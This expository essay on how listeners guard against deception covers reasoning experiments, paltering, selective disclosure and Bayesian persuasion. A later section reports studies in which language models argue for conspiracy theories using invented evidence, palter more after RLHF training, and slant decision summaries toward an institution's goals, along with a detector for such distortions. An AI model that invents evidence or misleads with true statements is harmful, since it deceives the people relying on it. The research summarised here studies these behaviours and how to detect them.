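Psychologists have often used a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966 to study reasoning. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although no letter on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

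In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to American students. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If 9% of students can solve the task alone, only about 40% of such groups would include at least one of them. Even if those groups all adopted the right answer, the other groups' successes must have come from discussion.

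In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether reasoning groups do well by following their most confident member, and concluded that arguments explained the groups' success better than confidence did. But the puzzle is unusually favourable to good arguments, because once somebody points out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, the others can see that she is right without knowing anything else about the world.

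### Rejecting one's own argument

People might seem more critical of others' arguments than of their own only because others' arguments are worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people judge their own arguments without realising it. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. They then showed participants each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and someone else's different answer and explanation, and let them change their minds.

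On one problem, Trouche and colleagues told participants they had given an answer they hadn't, and presented their real answer and explanation as another person's. Afterwards the researchers described the trick, and 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The researchers excluded these people and a few whose responses were hard to classify, which left 108.

Of those 108 participants, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of their arguments for right ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

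The switch always replaced a wrong answer with the right one, or a right answer with a common wrong one. Participants who rejected their own bad arguments were therefore keeping the right answer, and they may have recognised it on a second look. A second experiment, with 174 people, makes this less likely. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then saw the problem again when they had to write an argument. Among the 86 people in the main analysis, the share with the right answer fell from 53% to 43% after this second look. It rose to 64% only when they judged their own arguments as someone else's. They then rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

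By a rough comparison, people are better at evaluating arguments than at detecting lies. Participants in the second experiment accepted 57% of arguments for right answers but also 31% of arguments for wrong ones, so their acceptance should multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 1.8. When people judge a stranger's honesty from her manner, their belief multiplies the odds that she is telling the truth by only about 1.2.

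People who noticed the switch were left out of the analysis, and they had tended to do well on the problems. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* therefore suggests that those who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention alone wouldn't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But the percentages describe weaker or less careful reasoners, and nobody knows how the people who noticed the switch would have judged their own arguments.

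### Objections to the theory

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people reason rather poorly and that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but he objects that humans later also used it to reflect and to weigh the consequences of decisions. Sperber and colleagues suggest that even solitary thinkers are usually imagining a debate, with others or with themselves. They call this speculation but propose testing whether people reason better alone when encouraged to imagine a debate. Listeners could be good at judging arguments on either account, so the dispute matters more for the history of reasoning than for vigilance.

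Critics could also apply the theory to the debate about reasoning itself. If people are good at judging arguments, scientific debate should gradually eliminate wrong theories, yet the traditional view of reasoning has survived for centuries. Mercier and Sperber (2019) admit that they have no worked-out explanation for its success. They suggest that although people argue well, they think badly about argument in the abstract, and so underestimate how much an exchange of arguments can achieve.

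A more serious limitation is that people examine arguments carefully mainly when they disagree with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues cite experiments from 1983 by Jonathan Evans and two others, in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted more arguments for it and were worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. A speaker should therefore find it easier to persuade a listener of something he would like to believe. The tests also used problems whose answers anyone can verify on the spot, and people seldom argue about such things.

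### A speaker who can argue either side

If listeners judge arguments well, a speaker should find it easier to argue for what is true, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them. But a speaker willing to invent evidence can choose whatever would be most convincing. Researchers can use language models to compare these advantages, since the same model can argue either side of a question with equal fluency.

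In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with a model that offered each person tailored counter-evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes similar results soon after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, which suggests that the model's success didn't depend on decades of published rebuttals. But the model argued only against the theories in these studies, so they can't show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for them.

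*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it on a scale from 0 to 100, where the rating had to be between 25 and 75. They then exchanged up to ten messages with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

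The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models. In all but the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the model's supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory.

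| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

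When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, arguments for and against the theories were about equally persuasive, and in the fourth, which side was more persuasive depended on the model. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored instructions to argue for the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

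In the first two experiments, participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it, and they thought it no more biased. Costello and colleagues also report a pooled analysis of all four experiments in which the ratings favoured the debunking side, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

Arguing for the truth had three other advantages. First, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants in that group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory.

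Second, corrections reversed the harm. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and reached 99% after GPT-4o gave him invented evidence. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims reduced his confidence to 10%. On average, the corrections in the first experiment reduced belief by 19 points, leaving it about 6 points lower than before the first conversation. But the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came immediately, the experimenters had told participants that the first model had probably misled them, and the correcting model had the full transcript. Someone who comes across a correction weeks later may not connect it with what they heard.

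Third, people were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the models argued against the theories, the share who would post in support of them fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theories raised it by less than 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. People may check a claim more carefully when their own reputation depends on it, but the posts were imaginary, and people might behave differently with real ones.

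Instructing the model to use only true claims reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds, while arguments against one remained about as persuasive as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was assigned to support the theory, the model didn't do so, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to these conversations, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the usual effect, which accounts for about 4 of the 7 points lost. The remaining effect may come from using true premises selectively.

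All the participants started out unsure, so they had few firm beliefs to check the arguments against. People who already rejected a theory might have been much harder to convince.

### Premises the listener can't check

To evaluate an argument fully, a listener has to judge whether its premises are true and whether they support the conclusion. Judging the support is usually easier, because the argument itself contains most of what he needs. If a model's argument cites a 1994 government report describing secret spraying over a particular town, he can see at once that such a report would support the theory, but he can't tell from the argument whether the report exists.

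Participants had little opportunity to check the claims. The typical conversation with standard GPT-4o lasted less than six minutes and included about 13 checkable claims from the model. Nearly nine in ten of Gemini's supporting claims were false, but the model still raised belief by 16 points. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check facts during a conversation, so claims that only look like facts can persuade them too.

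The listener therefore has to accept unfamiliar premises on trust, even though arguments are meant to make trust less necessary. In the Wason task, the listener has all the relevant information, and Barbara's argument about Steve is nearly as safe to accept if Andy has noticed the visits himself. If he hasn't, she could invent them without weakening her argument, and Andy could correctly judge that the visits support her conclusion but still end up believing something false.

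The truth-only experiment suggests that judging whether premises support a conclusion is still worthwhile when something else keeps the premises true. The same model, arguing for the same kinds of theory, persuaded people much less when it could not make up its evidence. Outside an experiment, a listener seldom knows whether a speaker has to tell the truth. If he suspects that one of her 13 claims is false but can't tell which, he has to check them all or rely on what he thinks of her.

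## Misleading with true statements

A listener could check every claim a speaker makes, find them all true, and still end up with a false belief. Suppose a man is selling a car that twice failed to start in the past year and needed a mechanic both times. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. He tells her that it drives very smoothly and that it started without trouble last week in freezing weather. Both statements are true, and she concludes that the car has been reliable.

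The example comes from experiments on paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. The seller would be lying if he said the car had never had problems. He would be misleading by omission if the buyer remarked that the car seemed perfect and he didn't correct her. Omission works only on someone who already has the wrong idea or doesn't ask, while a palterer can create the wrong idea himself.

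Paltering also differs from ambiguity. Steffi misled Paul about the talk because "Lewis" could refer to two people, but nothing the car seller says has a second meaning.

Honest simplification is harder to tell apart from paltering, because every speaker leaves things out. A teacher who says that water boils at 100°C doesn't mention that it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on deception by language models, don't count an answer as deceptive just because it is abbreviated or omits irrelevant details. A rough test is whether the speaker would mind if the listener learned the missing fact. The seller would mind if anyone mentioned the mechanic, while the teacher would happily explain the effect of altitude.

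### What the listener adds

Paul Grice explained how people convey more than they literally say. They expect each other to give enough information, to say only what they believe, to keep to the point and to be clear. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver infers that it is probably open, since the reply would otherwise be useless. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

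The car buyer reasons similarly, probably without noticing:

1. She asked about problems, and the seller told her how well the car runs.
2. His reply answers her question only if the car has been reliable.
3. If it had broken down, he would know and would have told her.

The buyer wrongly concludes that the car has had no problems, which the seller never said. He has met Grice's expectation that speakers tell the truth but not the expectation that they give enough information, and she can't tell that he has left anything out.

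None of the listener's filters is well suited to catching this. The seller's statements are plausible, and because they are true, none can later be held against him as false. They also give the buyer some reason to think the car is reliable, so she isn't making a crude error of logic. A fact-checker who compared each statement with the car would find nothing to correct, because the only false claim is one the buyer inferred.

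A listener can't easily avoid being misled by true statements by sticking to their literal meanings. Andy had to assume that Barbara was telling him something worth knowing in order to understand that Joan could afford champagne. A listener who never made such assumptions would miss much of what honest people tell them.

A direct question helps only if the listener notices that the answer doesn't match it. In January 1998, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so his present-tense answer was true, but Lehrer had asked about the past.

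### Paltering in negotiations

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In the first pilot, 100 people read definitions of lying, paltering and omission and correctly sorted an average of 7.9 out of nine examples. In the second, 52% of 184 executives on a negotiation course said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 57% said they misled by omission, but only 21% said they lied outright. Of the executives, 32% thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied.

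One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, three of her four co-authors say that she was involved in data collection only for the second pilot in this paper, and the fourth doesn't know. The doubt therefore falls mainly on the figures for how common paltering is. One co-author, Todd Rogers, has posted the raw data for that pilot online.

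In the first experiment, more people were willing to palter than to lie, even though paltering was less likely to earn them a bonus. The 550 participants imagined selling the unreliable car and received a real $1 bonus if the sale went through. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of the bonus. Half of them could instead lie, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% did so. The others could instead palter, which raised it to 60%, and 71% did so.

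In the second experiment, 80 students each tried to sell an imaginary piece of land, which was worth most to a buyer who planned to develop it commercially. The buyers worked for the researchers, and all of them planned to do this. When the students asked about their plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied and said they would build homes, and some paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The table shows what the sellers then believed, the lowest price they would accept, and how honest they thought the buyer was once they knew the truth.

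| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest acceptable price | Honesty rating afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering deceived the sellers about as well as lying did, and the small differences between the two in the table were not statistically significant. Until the sellers learned the truth, they trusted the palterers as much as they trusted the honest buyers.

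These buyers always offered $60 million, so misleading the seller almost never lost them the deal. In a later experiment, 98 pairs of participants negotiated online. Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more on the deals they closed than buyers told to be honest, but 15% of them failed to reach a deal, compared with 2% of the honest group. With the failed deals included, average profits were almost the same, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million. The comparison is less clear because only about half of the honest group gave an honest answer, and a fifth of them paltered anyway.

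Palterers also seem to underestimate how badly others will judge them. On a seven-point scale, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. Such a reaction could deter paltering, but in every experiment the researchers told the victims that they had been misled. Rogers and colleagues note that nobody knows how often people discover a palter in ordinary life. Someone who does discover one may also find it hard to warn others, since the palterer can truthfully reply that everything he said was accurate.

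### Three good trials out of ten

Selective reporting is a form of paltering that is easy to analyse with Bayes' rule. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug and reports only the three that had favourable results. Suppose also that a trial has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and that a listener starts out thinking the drug is as likely to work as not.

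Each favourable result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7. A listener who takes the three reports as a fair sample multiplies the odds by (7/3)³, or 12.7, and becomes 93% sure that the drug works. A listener who knows that there were ten trials, and that the company reports every favourable one, can infer that the other seven were unfavourable. He multiplies the odds by (7/3)³ × (3/7)⁷, or 0.034, and becomes only 3% sure that the drug works.

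Both have read the same three true reports and applied the rule correctly. They differ only in how they think the company chose what to report, and there are other possibilities:

| What the listener assumes | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| The company ran three trials and reported them all | 93% |
| It ran ten and reported every favourable one | 3% |
| It ran ten and reported three favourable ones, but may have had more | 62% |
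| It ran either three or ten, which are equally likely, and reported every favourable one | 55% |

The last listener only suspects that the company has hidden something, but his suspicion makes three favourable trials almost worthless as evidence. If the company was honest and ran only three, he misses most of what he could have learned from them.

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in a more general model. In one example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved, without adding that most did not. In the model, a credulous listener assumes that the speaker wants to inform him, so he learns quickly from cooperative speakers, but a biased speaker can easily persuade him. A vigilant listener allows for a possible bias and considers what else the speaker could have said.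 If most patients had improved, the investigator would presumably have said "most", so "some" suggests that most didn't. Vigilant listeners learned more slowly but got closer to the truth, even when the speaker wanted only to persuade.

This result applies to ideal reasoners, who know what the alternatives were, but real listeners often don't know that there were seven other trials, or that anyone could choose between them.

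### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if a seller can prove what he knows, and buyers assume the worst about whatever he doesn't prove, he can't gain by withholding anything and all the information comes out.

Suppose inspectors give hotels hygiene scores from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. A hotel can show guests its certificate or keep quiet, but can't forge one. If no hotel showed its certificate, guests would expect an average score of 3, so hotels with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs. Guests would then know that a silent hotel has a 1, 2 or 3, and would expect a 2 on average, so hotels with a 3 would show theirs too. The expected score of a silent hotel would then fall to 1.5, so hotels with a 2 would also show theirs. Only hotels with a 1 would stay silent, and guests could correctly infer their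 score. Economists call this unravelling.

This depends on guests knowing that the hotel has a certificate to show. Suppose that inspectors have visited only half of the hotels, and guests can't tell which. A silent hotel may then have no score. Guests should expect an average of about 2.6 from silent hotels, so hotels with a 1 or a 2 can gain by staying silent. The drug company can hide bad trials in the same way if nobody knows how many it ran.

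Unravelling also depends on guests being suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a very similar laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Senders mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender said nothing, although they knew that the sender had seen the number and wanted a high guess.

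The senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. People with no special training could therefore predict how gullible their audience would be and adjust to it. Receivers became more sceptical when they were repeatedly told the right answer after guessing, but outside a laboratory people seldom find out what a silent speaker was hiding.

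A palterer makes the omission harder to notice than it was in this experiment. A hotel with a hygiene score of 2 can display an award for its breakfasts where its hygiene certificate should be, and guests who would have wondered about a blank space may not notice that the certificate is missing.

### When weak evidence backfires

Listeners can also be suspicious of the evidence a speaker presents. If a prosecutor's only evidence is one witness's circumstantial testimony, a juror may think the defendant is less likely to be guilty than before hearing it, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

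*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) introduced a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one of them. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

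Suppose the contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If she picked it at random, the judge should expect the five sticks to average 5.2 inches, since the other four would average 5. But if she showed her longest stick, none of the others is longer than 6 inches. Assuming all whole lengths were equally likely, the judge should then expect an average of about 3.8 inches, so the stick is evidence against her.

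The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then acted as judges. About two thirds expected the strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. The others' average stayed at 50. People who expected the speaker to select her evidence therefore allowed for that, while the others took the evidence more or less at face value.

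The experiment didn't manipulate people's expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Barnett and colleagues used attention checks and asked people to explain their answers, which makes this less likely. The judges also had an easy task by everyday standards. They knew what each contestant wanted, how many sticks there were and how long a stick could be, while a juror doesn't know how strong the evidence in a case could have been.

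A speaker can also adapt to this sort of suspicion. If she has only weak evidence and expects her audience to notice, she may do better to say nothing. If the audience is unsure whether she is biased, she may hold back her strongest argument to seem neutral. Barnett and colleagues think some of the people who expected a weaker stick may have been reasoning this way.

### True stories about vaccines

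Paltering and selective reporting may do more damage than falsehoods because more people see true stories. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They tested a sample of the stories in experiments with 18,725 people, predicted the effects of the rest using crowdsourced ratings and machine learning, and combined the predictions with data on how many people saw each link.

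Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged stories. But few people saw the flagged stories, and the total effect of unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines was 46 times as large. Accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination were among the most-viewed stories on Facebook. One widely shared *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that the authorities were investigating.

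The headline was true, but to interpret it readers also needed to know how many people die in any two-week period. If 1% of people die in an ordinary year, then about 38,000 of every 100 million will die in the two weeks after any given date, whether or not they have just been vaccinated. Some of them will have seemed healthy. Newspapers report such deaths because they are unusual, so a reader who takes the reports as a fair sample of what happens after vaccination makes the same mistake as the credulous reader of the drug trials.

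The journalists may not have meant to mislead anyone, so much of this isn't paltering. The total is also based on predictions about what people intended to do, not on a count of people who refused a vaccine. Still, a deceiver could produce the same effect on purpose by sharing accurate stories, and a system that removes only false stories wouldn't stop her.

### Paltering by language models

Language models also mislead with true statements, and their training may encourage it. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. In one test, the model acted as a shopping assistant that had information about the features of several products, while the customer could see only their prices.

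After the training, more than 80% of the answers got the top rating for customer satisfaction, but paltering increased by 57.8%. Liang and colleagues estimated that the harm to customers when an answer contained a palter nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 units. After training, these misleading truths did more harm than claims without any evidence, which left customers 0.53 units worse off. A customer who rates an answer highly before using the product is partly rating how good the answer made him feel, and a palter can make him feel very good.

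These results come from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models that were already old at the time. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering increased by only 7.9%. Another language model classified which answers counted as paltering. Its labels usually matched the majority of human raters, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, so people evidently find it hard to say when a true statement is misleading, even when they are looking for it.

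More recent models leave out very little when they are given the facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model versions, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, on writing summaries to help someone make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each summary drew on three favourable facts and three unfavourable ones. In one condition, the model had neutral instructions. In the other, it worked for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to buy, but was not told to mislead anyone.

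The models with a goal still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% for the neutral models. But they moved favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones, an effect that was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 versions, and all 12 used language that suited the institution better. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". The shift was large in scenarios about finance, the media and the workplace, and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

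This is a mild form of paltering at most, because a reader who gets all six facts can still weigh them. The models also had no chance to do what the drug company did, since the researchers chose the facts and kept them few enough to fit in a short summary. A model that searches through hundreds of documents has to omit most of what it finds, and these experiments don't show how a goal would affect what it omits.

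*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect such distortions by checking an answer for missing facts as well as false ones. A language model breaks the background information into single facts and weights each one by its importance to the decision. It then checks whether the answer omits, falsifies, steers away from or obscures each fact. These four faults correspond to Grice's four expectations. An answer containing only true statements can therefore still score badly because of what it leaves out.

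On 600 answers labelled by human experts, DECOR gave a deceptive answer a worse score than an honest one about 93.5% of the time, a modest gain over the 89.9% achieved by simply asking the same model whether an answer was deceptive. On a small set of longer conversations, DECOR scored only 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Its check for falsehoods contributed more than any of its other checks, which suggests that many of the deceptive answers contained false statements and were not pure palters.

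DECOR compares an answer with the information behind it, so a company or a regulator could use it to audit a chatbot whose source material they can read. A customer who asks the chatbot about a car usually has only the answer, and would have to find out about the mechanic before making the same comparison.

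## Bayesian persuasion: steering a rational listener

A drug company can influence people without hiding anything, by choosing which trials to run. Reporting only three good trials out of ten, by contrast, depends on people not knowing about the other seven. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a speaker can gain by choosing what to test. In its model, the speaker reports every result truthfully, and the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the speaker wants. The speaker can still get the decision he wants much more often than if all the facts came out.

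In the model, the state is the fact that matters to the listener, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The speaker and listener start with the same prior for each possible state. The speaker chooses an information plan, which fixes how likely each result is in each state. The listener sees the plan and the result, works out her posterior by Bayes' rule, and then takes an action that affects both her and the speaker.

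### Designing the investigation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. She thinks it equally bad to convict an innocent person and to acquit a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report everything he finds.

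His best plan always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. A blood test would do this if the culprit left blood of a type that three in seven people share. Out of 100 defendants, the possible investigations turn out like this:

| Investigation | Guilty people incriminated | Innocent people incriminated | Probability of guilt if incriminated | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
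| None | – | – | – | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 50% | 60 |
| Slightly less accurate | 30 | 31 | 49% | 0 |

The judge knows that 70 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still convicts 60 people. He doesn't order a DNA test, because it would lead to 30 fewer convictions.

Under this plan, the judge is certain that the people she acquits are innocent. If the test missed some guilty people, the prosecutor could choose a test that caught them, which would add convictions and make a positive result more convincing. After a positive result, the judge is only just sure enough to convict. If she were any surer, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and still persuade her.

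### Why he can't do better

The judge's possible posteriors must average to her prior. Before the investigation, she has a 60% chance of ending up at 50% and a 40% chance of ending up at 0%, so her average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals her prior. If she expected the result to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint, so some information plan can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. In the prosecutor's case, the posteriors must average 0.3 and each conviction requires a posterior of at least 0.5, so he can win convictions in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of cases.

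For more complicated problems they use a graph, with the listener's posterior on the horizontal axis and the speaker's payoff on the vertical one. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there on. Imagine stretching a string tightly over the top of this graph. It rises in a straight line from 0 to reach 1 at a posterior of 50%, and then runs flat. Mathematicians call this line the concave closure, and its height at the prior is the most that the speaker can get on average:

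*V*(*p*) = max E[*v*(*μ*)], subject to E[*μ*] = *p*

Here *p* is the prior, *μ* is the posterior, *v* is the speaker's payoff and E means the average. At a prior of 0.3, the string is at 0.6 and the graph below it is at 0, so persuasion raises the prosecutor's average payoff by 0.6.

If the string lies on the graph everywhere, the speaker gains nothing by informing the listener. If the graph curves upwards, the string touches it only at the two ends, and the speaker does best by revealing everything. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist decides whether to fund a study for a politician. He funds either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how closely their interests agree. In practice, however, industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the studies' audience is not fully rational, because sponsors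 distort results afterwards, or because their simple example gets the payoffs wrong.

### What the judge loses

The judge is not deceived, because half of the defendants she thinks are 50% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty. She is also no worse off than with no investigation, when she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. Under the prosecutor's plan, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. Free information can't make a listener who reasons correctly worse off on average, since she could ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms listeners, those listeners may not be fully rational.

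Persuasion can still harm people other than the listener. The plan sends 30 innocent people to prison, and the judge accepts this only because it also convicts 30 guilty people who would otherwise go free.

None of the three filters protects her. The test result is true, she already knows the prosecutor's motive, and the evidence supports her conclusion exactly as strongly as she thinks. But she never gets the results of a better investigation, because he chose not to run one.

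The judge could get a perfect investigation if she could bind herself in advance to acquit anyone whose guilt was uncertain, because ordering one would then be the prosecutor's best choice. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues along similar lines that the speaker's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, not just from having private information. But the judge would find her threat hard to carry out, because she would want to convict a defendant who was 95% likely to be guilty.

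### What it is worth to know the judge

The prosecutor's plan depends on knowing how sure the judge has to be to convict. Suppose she needs a 60% probability of guilt rather than 50%, perhaps because she thinks it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. Under the plan designed for 50%, she would convict nobody. Under the right plan, only 20 of the 70 innocent people are incriminated, so 30 of the 50 incriminated are guilty, and she convicts all 50.

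If the prosecutor is equally likely to face either kind of judge, he has these options:

| Plan | Convictions if she needs 50% | Convictions if she needs 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 50% | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Designed for 60% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Right plan for each judge | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method handles this uncertainty by averaging the prosecutor's payoff over the two kinds of judge. This confirms that no single plan leads to convictions in more than 50% of cases on average, so knowing which judge he faces raises his average conviction rate by 5 percentage points. The gain is larger when the judges differ more. If one kind needed to be 50% sure of guilt and the other 90%, the best single plan would lead to convictions in 33% of cases, and using the right plan for each judge would raise that to 47% on average.

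The prosecutor loses much more by underestimating how certain the judge must be to convict than by overestimating it. He loses every conviction if he assumes 50% and she needs 60%, but only 10 convictions per 100 defendants if he makes the opposite mistake. When in doubt, he should therefore give her better evidence than she may need. A judge who needs only 50% gains from this, because under the plan designed for 60% she is right about 80 defendants in 100 instead of 70, but she loses that benefit if he learns how she decides.

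### Keeping to the plan

The prosecutor also needs commitment, meaning that he can't change or hide a result he doesn't like. Suppose the blood test clears a defendant and nobody else has seen the result. The prosecutor would like to report a match. If the judge knows he can always do so, his reports become cheap talk and she acquits everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list situations where commitment is realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Someone who tries software sees the result herself. The speaker can even withhold results, as long as he can't fake them and the listener knows which tests he ran, because she will treat silence as bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that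 no other form of communication gains a speaker more than full commitment does.

Partial commitment can be enough to persuade. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) analyses a speaker who announces a plan but sometimes gets a chance to depart from it secretly. Suppose the prosecutor can replace the test result in 20% of cases, and the judge knows he will always replace it with a match. He can compensate by ordering a stricter test that incriminates only 2/7 of the innocent. He then still incriminates 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7 of the innocent, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. This works unless he can replace more than 3/7 of the results, in which case even a perfect test can't persuade her. Fréchette and colleagues warn that their predictions about commitment may fail when there are more than two states and two actions.

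### The prosecutor's problem in the laboratory

In a 2022 *Econometrica* study, Fréchette and colleagues tested the model on 384 students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose how often to send each message for each colour, and the receiver saw this plan. The message followed the plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%. Otherwise it came from a second plan, which the sender chose in secret after seeing the ball.

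Some senders could lie about the colour. Others could only tell the truth or withhold it, and for them the theory predicts, surprisingly, that more commitment leads to less information. When senders can't commit, receivers treat silence as a sign of a blue ball, so senders reveal every red one. A committed sender can instead promise to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. The ball is then red in half of the silent cases, which is just enough to make a rational receiver guess red.

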